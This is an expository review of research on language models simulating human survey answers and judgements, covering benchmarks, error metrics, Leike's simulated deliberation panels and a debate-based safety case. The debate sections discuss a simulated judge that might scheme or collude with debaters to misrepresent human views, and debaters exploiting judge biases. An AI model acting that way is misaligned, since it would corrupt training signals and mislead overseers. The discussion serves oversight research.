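# How accurately language models simulate human judgements on new questions

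## What it means to simulate a human judgement

A simulated judgement is a language model's prediction of the answer a person or group of people would give to a question. The question may come from an opinion poll or a psychology experiment, or it may ask which of two chatbot replies is better. Researchers score the prediction against the answers real people gave, called human reference answers.

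In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues reproduced aggregate patterns in US political surveys by giving a model short demographic descriptions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, credit that study with launching the "silicon sample", a set of simulated survey respondents. A digital twin simulates one real person, whose earlier answers or interview transcript go into the prompt. Market researchers use such simulations to pre-test products, social scientists use them to pilot experiments, and AI developers use them in place of the raters who compare a system's replies during training. Simulations are appealing because a few calls to a model take minutes, while a survey takes months. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the results. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) that part of the disagreement comes from treating different tasks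 as one.

### How a model produces an answer

A pretrained model, or base model, has learned one task from a very large body of text: given the text so far, predict the next piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token i in its vocabulary the model computes a number z_i, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

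p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the user picks. Lowering it makes the most likely token more probable, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

A researcher can get an opinion from such a model by arranging the text so that the next token has to be an answer. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 data sets of human answers, uses prompts that describe a group of people, give a question with lettered options, and end with the word "Answer" and an open bracket. The probabilities the model then gives to A, B and C serve as the predicted shares of people choosing each option. Even a very small model put up to 98% of its probability on the listed letters.

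Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on requests paired with good replies (instruction tuning), then reward it for replies that raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Hu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to affect the opinions a model expresses. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to things people write, so the model learns to spread probability over the whole range of views. Reward-based training instead favours one highly rated reply, even if that means ignoring other reasonable ones.

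The narrowing can be drastic. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of the calls. When they asked for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, they got A every time. They also gave the model a persona and a survey question and repeated the call 50 times. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, the answer never varied. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. On some tasks the top two logits differed by more than 14, which puts the odds in favour of the top answer at over a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. GPT-4o is now an old model, but five other families of assistants also returned one number far too often. In OLMo-2, whose developers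 publish every training stage, the mismatch between the requested and actual distributions of answers grew at each step of post-training.

Post-training does more than narrow a model's answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models predicted individual responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, though the average difference was small. The post-trained models' top choices also matched people's choices less often, which overconfidence alone would not explain. This loss seems avoidable, because a model the team had previously tuned on human choices predicted new experiments better than its base model did.

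Instead of reading token probabilities, researchers can ask the model for percentages. Hu and colleagues tell the assistant to "estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option" and to return whole numbers that sum to 100. The two methods can give very different results. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how a coin was biased. The models' token probabilities for heads were badly wrong, but the percentages they wrote were close. On opinion questions, GPT-4 missed the human answers by 0.229 with written percentages and by 0.550 with token probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap). An even split over the options missed by 0.363, so GPT-4 beat it with written percentages but did worse with token probabilities. Reading token probabilities can also be impractical. *Evaluating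 LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most commercial interfaces reveal only the few highest token probabilities, and that an answer several tokens long, such as an airport code, has no single probability to read.

A researcher can also have a model simulate many individual respondents and count their answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this "emulation" and a direct request for percentages "estimation". They tested both on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, emulation missed by 0.274 with the base model and 0.427 with the assistant, while estimation missed by 0.223 and 0.185 respectively. The base model's emulation was no more accurate than an even split, which missed by 0.271, except on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Base models were better at emulation, and assistants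 were mostly better at estimation. Models tuned on behavioural data don't follow this pattern. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled individual answers from it and last when they asked it for percentages.

### Averages, spreads and persons

Suppose that 70% of a group agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 10% disagree. If the answers are coded 1, 2 and 3, the group's average is 1.4. A prediction that 80% agree, nobody is neutral and 20% disagree has the same average, but it leaves out the neutral answers and doubles the share who disagree. That prediction is good enough for someone who needs only the average, but not for someone who wants to know how divided the group is. Models often get the spread of answers wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists several comparisons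 in which model answers varied less than human ones. Lower variance also inflates standardised effect sizes and distorts significance tests.

Predicting one person's answer is a separate problem. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that people who match on age, sex, income and party still answer differently, which limits how accurate any predictor can be when it has only a demographic description. Improving accuracy on individuals can also make the simulation of the group worse. In the group above, a simulator that draws its answers in the true proportions matches a randomly chosen member 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). One that draws from a 90/8/2 split matches 65% of the time, and one that always answers "agree" matches 70%. In this example, accuracy on individuals rises as the simulated distribution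 moves further from the true one. A claim that a model is "70% accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the model was predicting individuals or the group.

### What people say now and what they would say on reflection

A survey records what respondents say at the time, often after a few seconds' thought. Their reflective judgement is what they would say after learning more about the matter and debating it with other people. The two could differ greatly on a question that most respondents have never considered.

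The data sets behind the scores in this section record people's present judgements. Hu and colleagues state that theirs captures behaviour at particular points in time and cannot test whether a model follows shifts in opinion. The experiments that Kolluri and colleagues collected come slightly closer to recording reflective judgements, because some participants read a headline or a short passage before answering, but this is still much less than a debate. A high score on such data is therefore evidence that a model can simulate present judgements, but not that it can simulate reflective ones.

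Binz and colleagues found one of the largest losses from post-training in reasoning tasks, and they suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the rules of thumb and biases that people show. On a logic puzzle with a checkable solution, the model's better answer may predict what people would say if they thought harder. Making the same claim about a moral or political question requires evidence from people who have actually done that thinking. Without it, the model's departure from the survey is an error.

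### How new a question can be

A held-out question is one whose human answers stayed out of the data that the model trained on or saw in its prompt. That definition covers very different degrees of novelty. Take a model that has already met the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", put to US adults:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Do you favour or oppose a higher legal wage floor?" |
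| Item on a familiar topic | "Should waiters who earn tips get the full minimum wage?" |
| Topic | "Should cities let delivery robots use the pavement?" |
| Study published after the training cut-off | A minimum-wage poll that appeared after the developers stopped collecting text |
| Population | The original question, put to teenagers in Kenya |

Each row is a distribution shift, a change between the questions a model learned from and those it is given later. The first three rows run roughly from easy to hard. The other two are independent of that order. For example, a poll from last week may repeat a question from the 1970s, so the model can't have copied the poll's results, but the question may still be familiar to it.

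A model's measured accuracy depends on how new the question is to it. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) separates three kinds of gap in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults: answers that a respondent skipped, years in which a question wasn't asked, and questions that the survey never asked. Its models did well at filling in missing years but only modestly on questions never asked. Kolluri and colleagues found that training on human answers improved the match by 71% for new conditions of a study the model had partly seen, but by 26% for entirely new studies. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Pew surveys and tested them separately on unseen topics, another institution's survey, and subpopulations left out of training. Every such result needs a similar label stating what was new in the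 test.

Training data may contain a reworded version of a question even if it doesn't contain the question itself. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every task in a set of short Python exercises and for 76% of a set of contest problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When they trained the model on reworded versions of half of a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and on the other half, which had no duplicates in that training.

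Those are coding and reasoning tests, but it seems safe to infer that the finding applies to surveys too, since pollsters deliberately repeat and adapt items to track trends. Hu and colleagues think the risk is smaller for their benchmark because the raw answers are in statistical file formats that web scrapers cannot read as text, and because the best models scored only about 60 out of 100 even on the US survey most likely to have leaked. That is a fair argument against memorised tables, but a model can also answer a freshly worded question from newspaper reports of what most Americans think about the subject. Such knowledge is legitimate and useful for prediction, but a score that depends on it will not generalise to subjects that nobody has polled. Hullman and colleagues therefore want tests on models with documented training data or on studies later than the training cut-off. They cite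 a review of 53 studies in which only one had compared a model with human forecasters on new scenarios.

### Scores, ceilings and baselines

**Correlation** measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. It ignores scale, so if three experiments shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is still 1.

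**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the predicted and actual values, (1/n) Σ |predicted − actual|. For those three experiments it is 4 points. Some researchers divide each absolute error by the width of the answer scale, subtract the result from 1, and call this "accuracy", as in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set for building digital twins. This score makes predictions look better than they are. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins scored 0.748 and random answers scored 0.629.

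**Total variation distance** compares two sets of answer shares, p for people and q for the model. It is ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|, the fraction of simulated respondents who would have to switch answers to reproduce the human result. It treats all switches alike, while the Wasserstein distance, which the same studies often use, also counts how far along the scale each respondent would have to move.

No predictor can be perfect, because people do not always repeat their own answers and surveys reach only a sample. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. For individuals, researchers usually approximate it by asking the same people the same questions twice. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that participants repeated 79.5% of their General Social Survey answers two weeks later. A predictor could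 exceed this kind of estimate by always picking a wavering person's most likely answer. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also notes that some people really change their minds between the two surveys.

The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with human averages is the square root of those averages' reliability. This ceiling was .90 in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), because about a fifth of the apparent difference between societies was sampling noise. For the share of people choosing each answer, Suh and colleagues compared the full result with an even split across the answers, which gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.178. Samples redrawn from the real respondents gave 0.031, so a model that scored 0.031 would be as good as a fresh sample.

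Baselines are simple methods that a simulation has to beat to be useful. Uniform guessing gives every option the same share. A demographic average predicts the usual answer of real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. Chen and colleagues argue that individual accuracy can't be interpreted without this average, and results from Park and colleagues support them. A model given only demographic traits matched 60.4% of individual answers, only 1.1 percentage points more than giving everybody the sample's most common answer (59.3%). Random guessing matched 35%.

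A third baseline is the answer of one other member of the group, which is what a researcher gets by hiring a single substitute respondent. In the 70/20/10 group, this answer is right 54% of the time, while the most common answer is right 70% of the time. A study that compares a model only with another person therefore uses an easier baseline.

### A worked example

Let people split 70/20/10 over three options, and let the model predict 90/8/2.

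| Option | People | Model | Gap | Even split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Disagree | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| Half the sum of gaps | | | **0.20** | | **0.367** |

Hu and colleagues turn such distances into a score on which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting an even split across the options. The score here is 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.367), or about 45. The model named the most popular answer and ranked all three options correctly, but it still scored less than half of the maximum because it put dissenters at one in fifty instead of one in ten. Predicting that everybody would answer "agree" would have scored 18.

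The earlier prediction of 80/0/20 is also at a distance of 0.20 and scores 45, but it has too many opponents, while 90/8/2 has too few. Their Wasserstein distances differ, at 0.20 steps along the scale for 80/0/20 and 0.28 for 90/8/2.

The published benchmark, on which the best model of 2025 scored about 41, divides by the even split's average distance across the whole data set instead of its distance on each question. Hu and colleagues use the average because the distance on a single question is zero when people split evenly, and the formula would then divide by zero. If that average were 0.335, the figure for their general-population questions taken together, the prediction of 90/8/2 would score 40 instead of 45.

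## Theory of when a simulated judge can stand in for people

Anyone who uses simulated judgements on a new question infers that, because the model matched people on questions that had human reference answers, it will also match them on questions that have none. The argument for this inference starts with how models learn.

### Why predictions might carry over

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of next tokens given the preceding text. A writer's earlier sentences are evidence about the later ones, so a model can lower its penalty by inferring what sort of person is writing.

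In an online forum where half the members distrust government regulation and half welcome it, 90% of the distrustful members but only 20% of the others might write that they oppose a new proposal. A model that can't tell the members apart does best by predicting 55% opposition. Its average penalty is 0.99 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for guessing a fair coin toss. A model that infers each member's leaning from earlier posts lowers the penalty to 0.60 bits. Training text contains far more pairings of writer and topic than a model could store one by one, so it is more efficient to learn which opinions go together. The model can then apply that knowledge to a proposal nobody has discussed yet.

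Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people want), gave an informal version of this theory in a 2023 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said large language models help with alignment partly because they "know so much about humans".

Researchers disagree about how far this knowledge extends. According to Hullman and colleagues, some claim only that a validated model will still match people when details of an experiment change, such as the number of rounds in a game. The creators of Centaur, the behavioural model, claim that it can simulate people in any experiment that words can describe. The argument from pretraining better supports the narrower claim. The training penalty is averaged over text that people have written, so being right about subjects with almost no text barely lowers it. A model's accuracy on those subjects depends on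 whether the new question divides people as familiar questions do. A question about the minimum wage for waiters probably does, but one about whether heirs should be allowed to switch off a chatbot trained on a dead relative's letters may not.

### Why they might not

A model can also match people because it was trained on the results. A test on some questions shows how a model will do on others only if the model hasn't trained on any of them. Hullman and colleagues take this condition, called "no training leakage", from econometric work by Ludwig and others. Suppose a model is off by 5 points on questions whose results were in its training data and by 20 points on the rest. If 80% of the test questions are in the first group, the average error on the test is 8 points, but the error on new questions will be 20 points.

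Manning and Horton avoided this condition by listing every variant of a family of economic games, drawing a random sample, and collecting human answers for the sampled games. They used part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to estimate accuracy. The estimate is valid for the whole family even if the model has memorised some of the games. But the method needs a complete list of questions, and nobody can list the value questions that a chatbot will be asked next year.

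Another difficulty is that many people never write down what they think. Suppose 60% of a population favour a policy and the rest oppose it, but only 2% of supporters post about it, compared with 8% of opponents. Supporters then write 27% of the posts, so a model that predicted the posts perfectly would underestimate support by 33 points. A model also trained on opinion polls can correct for this, but only on subjects that polls have covered. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models predicted older people and other groups with a small presence online less accurately. In one of them, models given a demographic identity produced answers closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what its members say. We would expect this if outsiders write much of the text about a group.

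Errors that differ between groups can bias an estimate even when they are small and average out to zero. Hullman and colleagues give the example of regressing donations on political affiliation. Let Z be 1 for supporters of one party and 0 for supporters of the other, and let ε be the model's error in predicting donations. The estimated gap between the parties is then wrong by Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z). If the parties are equal in size, the true gap is $4, and the model predicts $1 too much for the party that donates more and $1 too little for the other, the average error is zero but the estimated gap is $6. In a simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The same kind of bias arises with a simulated judge if its errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as length or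 a confident tone.

The methods researchers use to spot such errors in people work less well on models. Psychologists have spent decades learning how people go wrong, and they can ask a respondent to explain an odd answer. Models make different mistakes. For example, Hullman and colleagues describe models that define a concept such as metaphor correctly but fail to recognise examples of it, which a person who understood the definition would find easy. Slightly rewording a prompt can also change a model's answer. A model's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached a prediction, because it often leaves out features of the prompt that affected the prediction. Researchers can therefore infer less from a few successful checks of a model than from the same checks of a person.

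In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such errors "alien mistakes" when AI systems make them while doing research. In their example, a system writes a test for deceptive behaviour and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for it.

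Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulations are useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run on people. But they conclude that matching human answers in past tests can't justify substituting a model for people in a study meant to confirm a hypothesis. For such studies, they recommend combining the simulation with some human data and statistically correcting the simulation's errors. To substitute the model outright, a researcher would have to show that its errors don't affect the quantity being estimated, and anyone who could show that would no longer need the simulation. This seems right for science, where a wrong estimate is reported as a finding. An AI developer may be able to accept a rougher match, depending on what the simulated judgements are for.

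### Leike's simulated panels

One such use is deciding how chatbots should handle questions of value, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke or what to say about abortion. Reasonable people disagree on these questions even when they have the same information. Staff at AI companies mostly decide the answers themselves. In the blog post *A proposal for importing society's values*, Leike (2023) suggested simulating a more democratic process.

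The model for it is deliberative democracy, in which a small group of citizens, drawn at random, study a question, debate it and reach a decision. Such a group, known as a mini-public, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to run. Nobody could convene one for each of the millions of judgements that go into training a chatbot. Leike wants a cheap approximation for those judgements and would leave important decisions to people. His procedure has four steps:

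1. Developers collect value questions, for instance by hiring people to pick out chatbot conversations on politically sensitive subjects or in grey areas of the company's content policy.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions while the developers record them. AI assistants gather the facts and possible compromises, so that participants can concentrate on values. Each participant also writes a page or two on the experiences and convictions behind their views, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.
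3. Developers train a model to imitate each participant's contributions, given that participant's background text.
4. When a new question arises, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate on it, and a fixed rule turns the result into an answer. The rule could be a vote, or the copies could continue until they find a compromise.

Leike imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's replies that a user could press to dispute the reply. This would start a simulated panel debate, which the user could read in full or join. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

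Measuring whether a model imitates people well is harder than training it to do so. The ordinary training loss mostly reflects choice of words, which hardly matters here. Participants could rate how well the model represents them. Leike considers agreement with the decisions of real mini-publics the measure closest to the goal, but each comparison requires convening one. He also wants developers to keep checking some simulated results against real people once the system is in use.

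That check works only when the background in the prompt belongs to someone who could take part in a deliberation. Leike says so himself, but he also sees it as an advantage that simulated panels can include people no recruiter could find, even members of groups that don't exist. No one can run the check on those participants, so the more of them a panel includes, the more its answers depend on the untested claim that the model generalises.

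Leike concedes that the people whose deliberations developers record have far more influence than anyone else, and that most of the public takes no part. He also concedes that the voting rule can decide the outcome, and that no person is responsible when a decision turns out badly. He adds that pretrained models carry stereotypes and may always perform worse on rare opinions and on questions far from the training examples. Finally, he notes that a democratic process can give a silly answer, as when an online poll chose the name Boaty McBoatface for a British research ship.

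The most serious concession about the simulation's accuracy is that the models of early 2023 were not yet good at imitating a person who learns about a subject and changes their mind. This may no longer be true. But changes of mind distinguish a deliberation from a poll, and the survey scores in the previous section do not measure them.

Some objections would apply even if the simulation were perfect. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because parts of the democratic process have value in themselves and not only for the results they produce. Leike's plan partly avoids this objection because it covers decisions that no public body would otherwise make. But he still lists the absence of real participants as a major drawback for its legitimacy.

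### The simulated judge in debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a simulated judge for questions of fact and excludes value judgements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is so capable that people can't easily tell whether its answers are right.

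Buhl and colleagues propose training an AI system through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides which one won, and the winner receives a reward. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single small claim, so the judge never has to assess the whole argument. Buhl and colleagues compare this with an imaginary procedure, too large to run, that sets out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each. They hypothesise that this procedure would give mostly true answers, and they want debate to reach the same answers without going through every argument.

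The judge is a model, which they label S. It simulates human judgement, H, which may come from one person or be an average over several. For S to be a good enough judge, two claims have to hold: H has bounded systematic error about reality, and S has bounded systematic error about H. If verdicts are scores, the relation is simple:

S − truth = (H − truth) + (S − H)

Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates to support the claim about H. In mathematics, researchers could compare human verdicts with known answers, although people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. Nobody has established how small the error has to be.

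For the claim about S, their main worry is scheming, where the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. They would test whether the model can deceive in this way. Marie Buhl, commenting online on the safety case as Marie_DB, adds that the judge could be much less capable than the debaters because it only has to match people in a narrow field.

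This leaves out the errors described above, which a model can make without bad intent. A model that has never seen people's views on a subject can misjudge them, and a test for deception would not detect the mistake. A weaker judge could make these errors worse, since Hullman and colleagues report that researchers have found that the largest commercial models mimic people best. The claim about S therefore needs direct comparisons with human verdicts as well as tests for scheming.

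### Random and systematic error

Both claims concern systematic error because Buhl and colleagues expect random error to average out over training. Suppose the honest debater should win every debate, but a careless judge picks the right winner only 60% of the time. Over 10,000 debates, the honest debater wins about 6,000, with a standard deviation of 49, so training still favours honesty but takes longer.

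Now suppose the judge is careful but is impressed by famous names, so that a dishonest debater who cites one wins 60% of the time. Running more debates doesn't help, because dishonest debaters who cite famous names will keep winning most of them. The error also spreads. Perhaps only 5% of debates mention a famous name at the start, but once the tactic is rewarded, debaters will use it wherever they can. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that training a system for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A later section covers experiments that have measured several biases of this kind in LLM judges.

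The averaging argument also works only if errors are independent. Different people make different mistakes, so averaging over more people reduces the error. S is a single model, and the previous section showed that an assistant may give the same reply every time to the same persona and question. If S does this, asking it a hundred times would not remove its mistake on that question. Such mistakes can cancel across many questions, but only if they follow no pattern that the debaters could learn.

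Systematic errors can add up or offset each other. Suppose a careful answer is worth 70 points and a confident one is worth 60. Human judges score the careful answer correctly but overrate the confident one by 8 points, so it gets 68 and still loses. The table adds two simulated judges, each differing from the human judges by 5 points on the confident answer.

| | Careful answer | Confident answer | Winner |
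|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 | Careful |
| Human judges (H) | 70 | 68 | Careful |
| Simulated judge, 5 points above H | 70 | 73 | Confident |
| Simulated judge, 5 points below H | 70 | 63 | Careful |

In the third row the errors add up to 13 points, and training would reward the wrong answer. Neither error alone would have caused this. For example, with accurate human judges, a simulated judge that was 5 points too generous would have scored the confident answer at 65. In the last row the errors partly cancel, so the simulated judge is only 3 points from the truth, closer than the people it simulates.

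A safety case can't rely on the errors cancelling out. If it only bounds the size of each error, the worst-case total is the sum of those bounds. There is also some reason to fear that the errors will point in the same direction. Hullman and colleagues note that models have tended to exaggerate the effects that experimenters find in people. A simulated judge that exaggerated human biases in the same way would produce the third row.

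### Questions that people have not settled

Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI safety, raised a further concern in the discussion of the safety case, that the system might drive the simulated humans "out of distribution" by giving them questions unlike any they learned from. This could happen gradually or suddenly, by accident or by design, and while the debaters are still in training. The concern applies to both error terms. S may fail to predict what people would say about a strange question, and the people themselves may give a confused answer or fall for an unfamiliar kind of argument.

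Marie Buhl (Marie_DB) replied that the safety case keeps the questions in deployment similar to those in training and continues to train the system while it is in use. The simulated judge could receive this online training too. Dai thought this would be hard.

The reply is strongest where people have a settled view that S has failed to learn. The developer collects human verdicts on a sample of the new questions, and S improves. Without new human data for S, the agent goes on learning from S's mistakes, because the online training that Buhl and colleagues describe in detail retrains the agent with the same reward function as before.

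Keeping the subject matter similar also doesn't guarantee that the judge will see similar questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up post from the institute, distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters put to the judge. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. If the debaters steer half of their disputes into that 1%, half of the verdicts will be wrong, even though the subject is the same and people are as reliable as before.

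As a partial remedy, the post proposes a debate in which one debater argues for a statement and the other against it, and the opponent may overrule the human answer on up to a fraction ε of questions. The proponent then wins only if the argument still holds with that many errors. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to give some questions to teams of experts with more time and see how often the verdict changes. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. This second method shows how much caution is practical, but not how often people are wrong.

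Online training has a deeper problem where people have no settled view, because H has no definite value until somebody decides how long people should think, what they should read, and in what order. For example, a panel might split 60 to 40 on a new question, while a similar panel splits 75 to 25 after hearing one set of arguments and a third splits 35 to 65 after hearing another. All three are genuine human judgements. S could learn to reproduce any of them, and more data of the same kind would not show which it ought to reproduce.

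The AI system may also influence the answer. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and found that the models substantially influenced their opinions. If the people who supply fresh verdicts have been talking to such a system, S will learn views that the system helped to form. S and H would then agree closely during online training while both drifted.

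Giving people more time may not solve this. Dai sees philosophy as people's general method for dealing with unfamiliar questions, but thinks it is slow and dependent on the path taken, since it is hard to talk people out of a bad argument once they accept it. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, was more hopeful. He compared existing philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is false but works over a wide range. Debaters might be able to show that a question lies outside a theory's range, even if people can't yet understand the better theory, and the system could then decline to answer. Dai objected that no one can specify the range of existing theories of rational choice as physicists can for Newton's laws. Irving also granted that developers would find the method uncompetitive if too many important questions fell outside the range.

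Abstaining seems the best available answer, but it accepts that a simulated judge can't yet stand in for people on these questions. How much this limits the judge's use depends on how many such questions there are. Buhl and colleagues remove the most obvious ones by excluding value judgements. But a year later Bowkis and colleagues, who include Buhl and Irving, argue that alignment research is full of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak, safe model reveals about a stronger one. They conclude that direct training on human feedback is insufficient for such tasks, because approval doesn't show that the work is correct. They consider debate as one remedy, but warn that existing versions have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

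### Faithful copies of mistaken people

If S reproduced H perfectly, S − H would be zero, but every human mistake would remain. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. A perfect simulation of those physicists would have endorsed the aether too. People who evaluate AI systems also have biases, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that these can cause systematic errors in the methods meant to help people check more capable models.

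A comment on the forum post *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* makes the same point about text prediction. Nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprint for one on today's internet is fictional or wrong. A pretrained model that predicts text well should therefore produce a blueprint that fails, because a working one would be a worse prediction of what people write.

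People may find mistakes in their own values harder to notice. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes a thought experiment in which ancient Greeks build a powerful AI around their own values. An accurate copy of Greek opinion would have included acceptance of slavery. The Greeks might have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, but they would still have had to turn this into something a machine could compute.

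One response is to improve the human judgement before simulating it. Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, choosing judges better, and adding rules that let debaters block the kinds of claim people tend to misjudge. Buhl (Marie_DB) also expects debate to help, since people can often assess a criticism they would not have thought of. Debate should therefore reduce H's error on questions where somebody can recognise a good criticism. The aether would have been a hard case for debate, since physicists needed the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 before they gave it up.

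A more ambitious response is to simulate what people would think if they were better informed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition as what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and understood themselves better. In the subtitle of his post, Leike presents his plan as a step towards this goal. He hopes eventually to make the simulated participants smarter without changing their values, but notes that education tends to change people's values too.

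Nobody has reference answers for such improvements. The two simulated judges in the table are both 5 points away from the human judges, so a comparison with people would give them the same score. Only the row of true values shows that one is better than the people it simulates and the other is worse. Mathematicians can establish the true values with a proof. For a question of value, the nearest substitute is to wait until people have thought further and then ask them again. Leike accepts this for his own plan. When people's moral views change, developers would record new deliberations and retrain the model, so the simulation could make moral progress only as fast as people do.

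## Comparisons with public opinion surveys

Opinion surveys ask thousands of people the same question and record their age, race, income and party. Researchers can use these answers to check whether a model predicts the overall result and whether it predicts which groups disagree.

### Simulated respondents

The most common test is to put the survey's questions to a silicon sample and count the answers. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). ChatGPT's averages came close to those of a real survey, but its answers varied too little, and the results changed over three months.

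*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports a test in which six Pew Research Center researchers built digital twins from profile information, asked them survey questions, and compared their answers with high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter on the overall results, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

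A test by the survey company Verasight shows how large such errors can get. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025. The submissions included a question about the state of democracy and one about whether the respondent could beat a velociraptor in a fight. A nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults took the survey. Morris and Leff then gave GPT-5.2 a description of each respondent, including their ideology, party and 2024 vote, and had the model answer one question per call.

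Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations do badly. It has published tables for individual questions, which lets outsiders check some of its claims. Pew also has a stake, since surveying people is its main work.

On 52 single-answer questions with 305 options in total, GPT-5.2's estimates of the share of respondents choosing each option were off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. These errors add up to about 85 points per question, a total variation distance of about 0.43.

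The average hides enormous differences between questions:

| Question | Average miss per option (points) |
|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests? | 2.5 |
| Is capitalism working for the average American? | 3.4 |
| Would you visit a "Trump Land" theme park? | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine? | 5.3 |
| Is customer service getting better or worse? | 27 |
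| Are workers who know AI less likely to lose their jobs? | 29 |
| Have you received inadequate medical care? | 30 |
| Do employers respect online degrees as much as others? | 33 |

Morris and Leff think a simulation works when the model has information about how different groups see an issue and the groups differ predictably. Both conditions hold for the first four questions, and the prompt included each person's vote. Vote and income are weak predictors of whether someone has had a bad experience with a doctor. Political questions had the smallest average error (12.1 points) and health care questions the largest (23.4).

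Morris and Leff excluded questions that allowed several answers from the average because GPT-5.2 did so badly on them. The model usually ticked only one or two options, and sometimes ticked "none of the above" alongside another. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had picked.

### Too little variety, and differences in the wrong places

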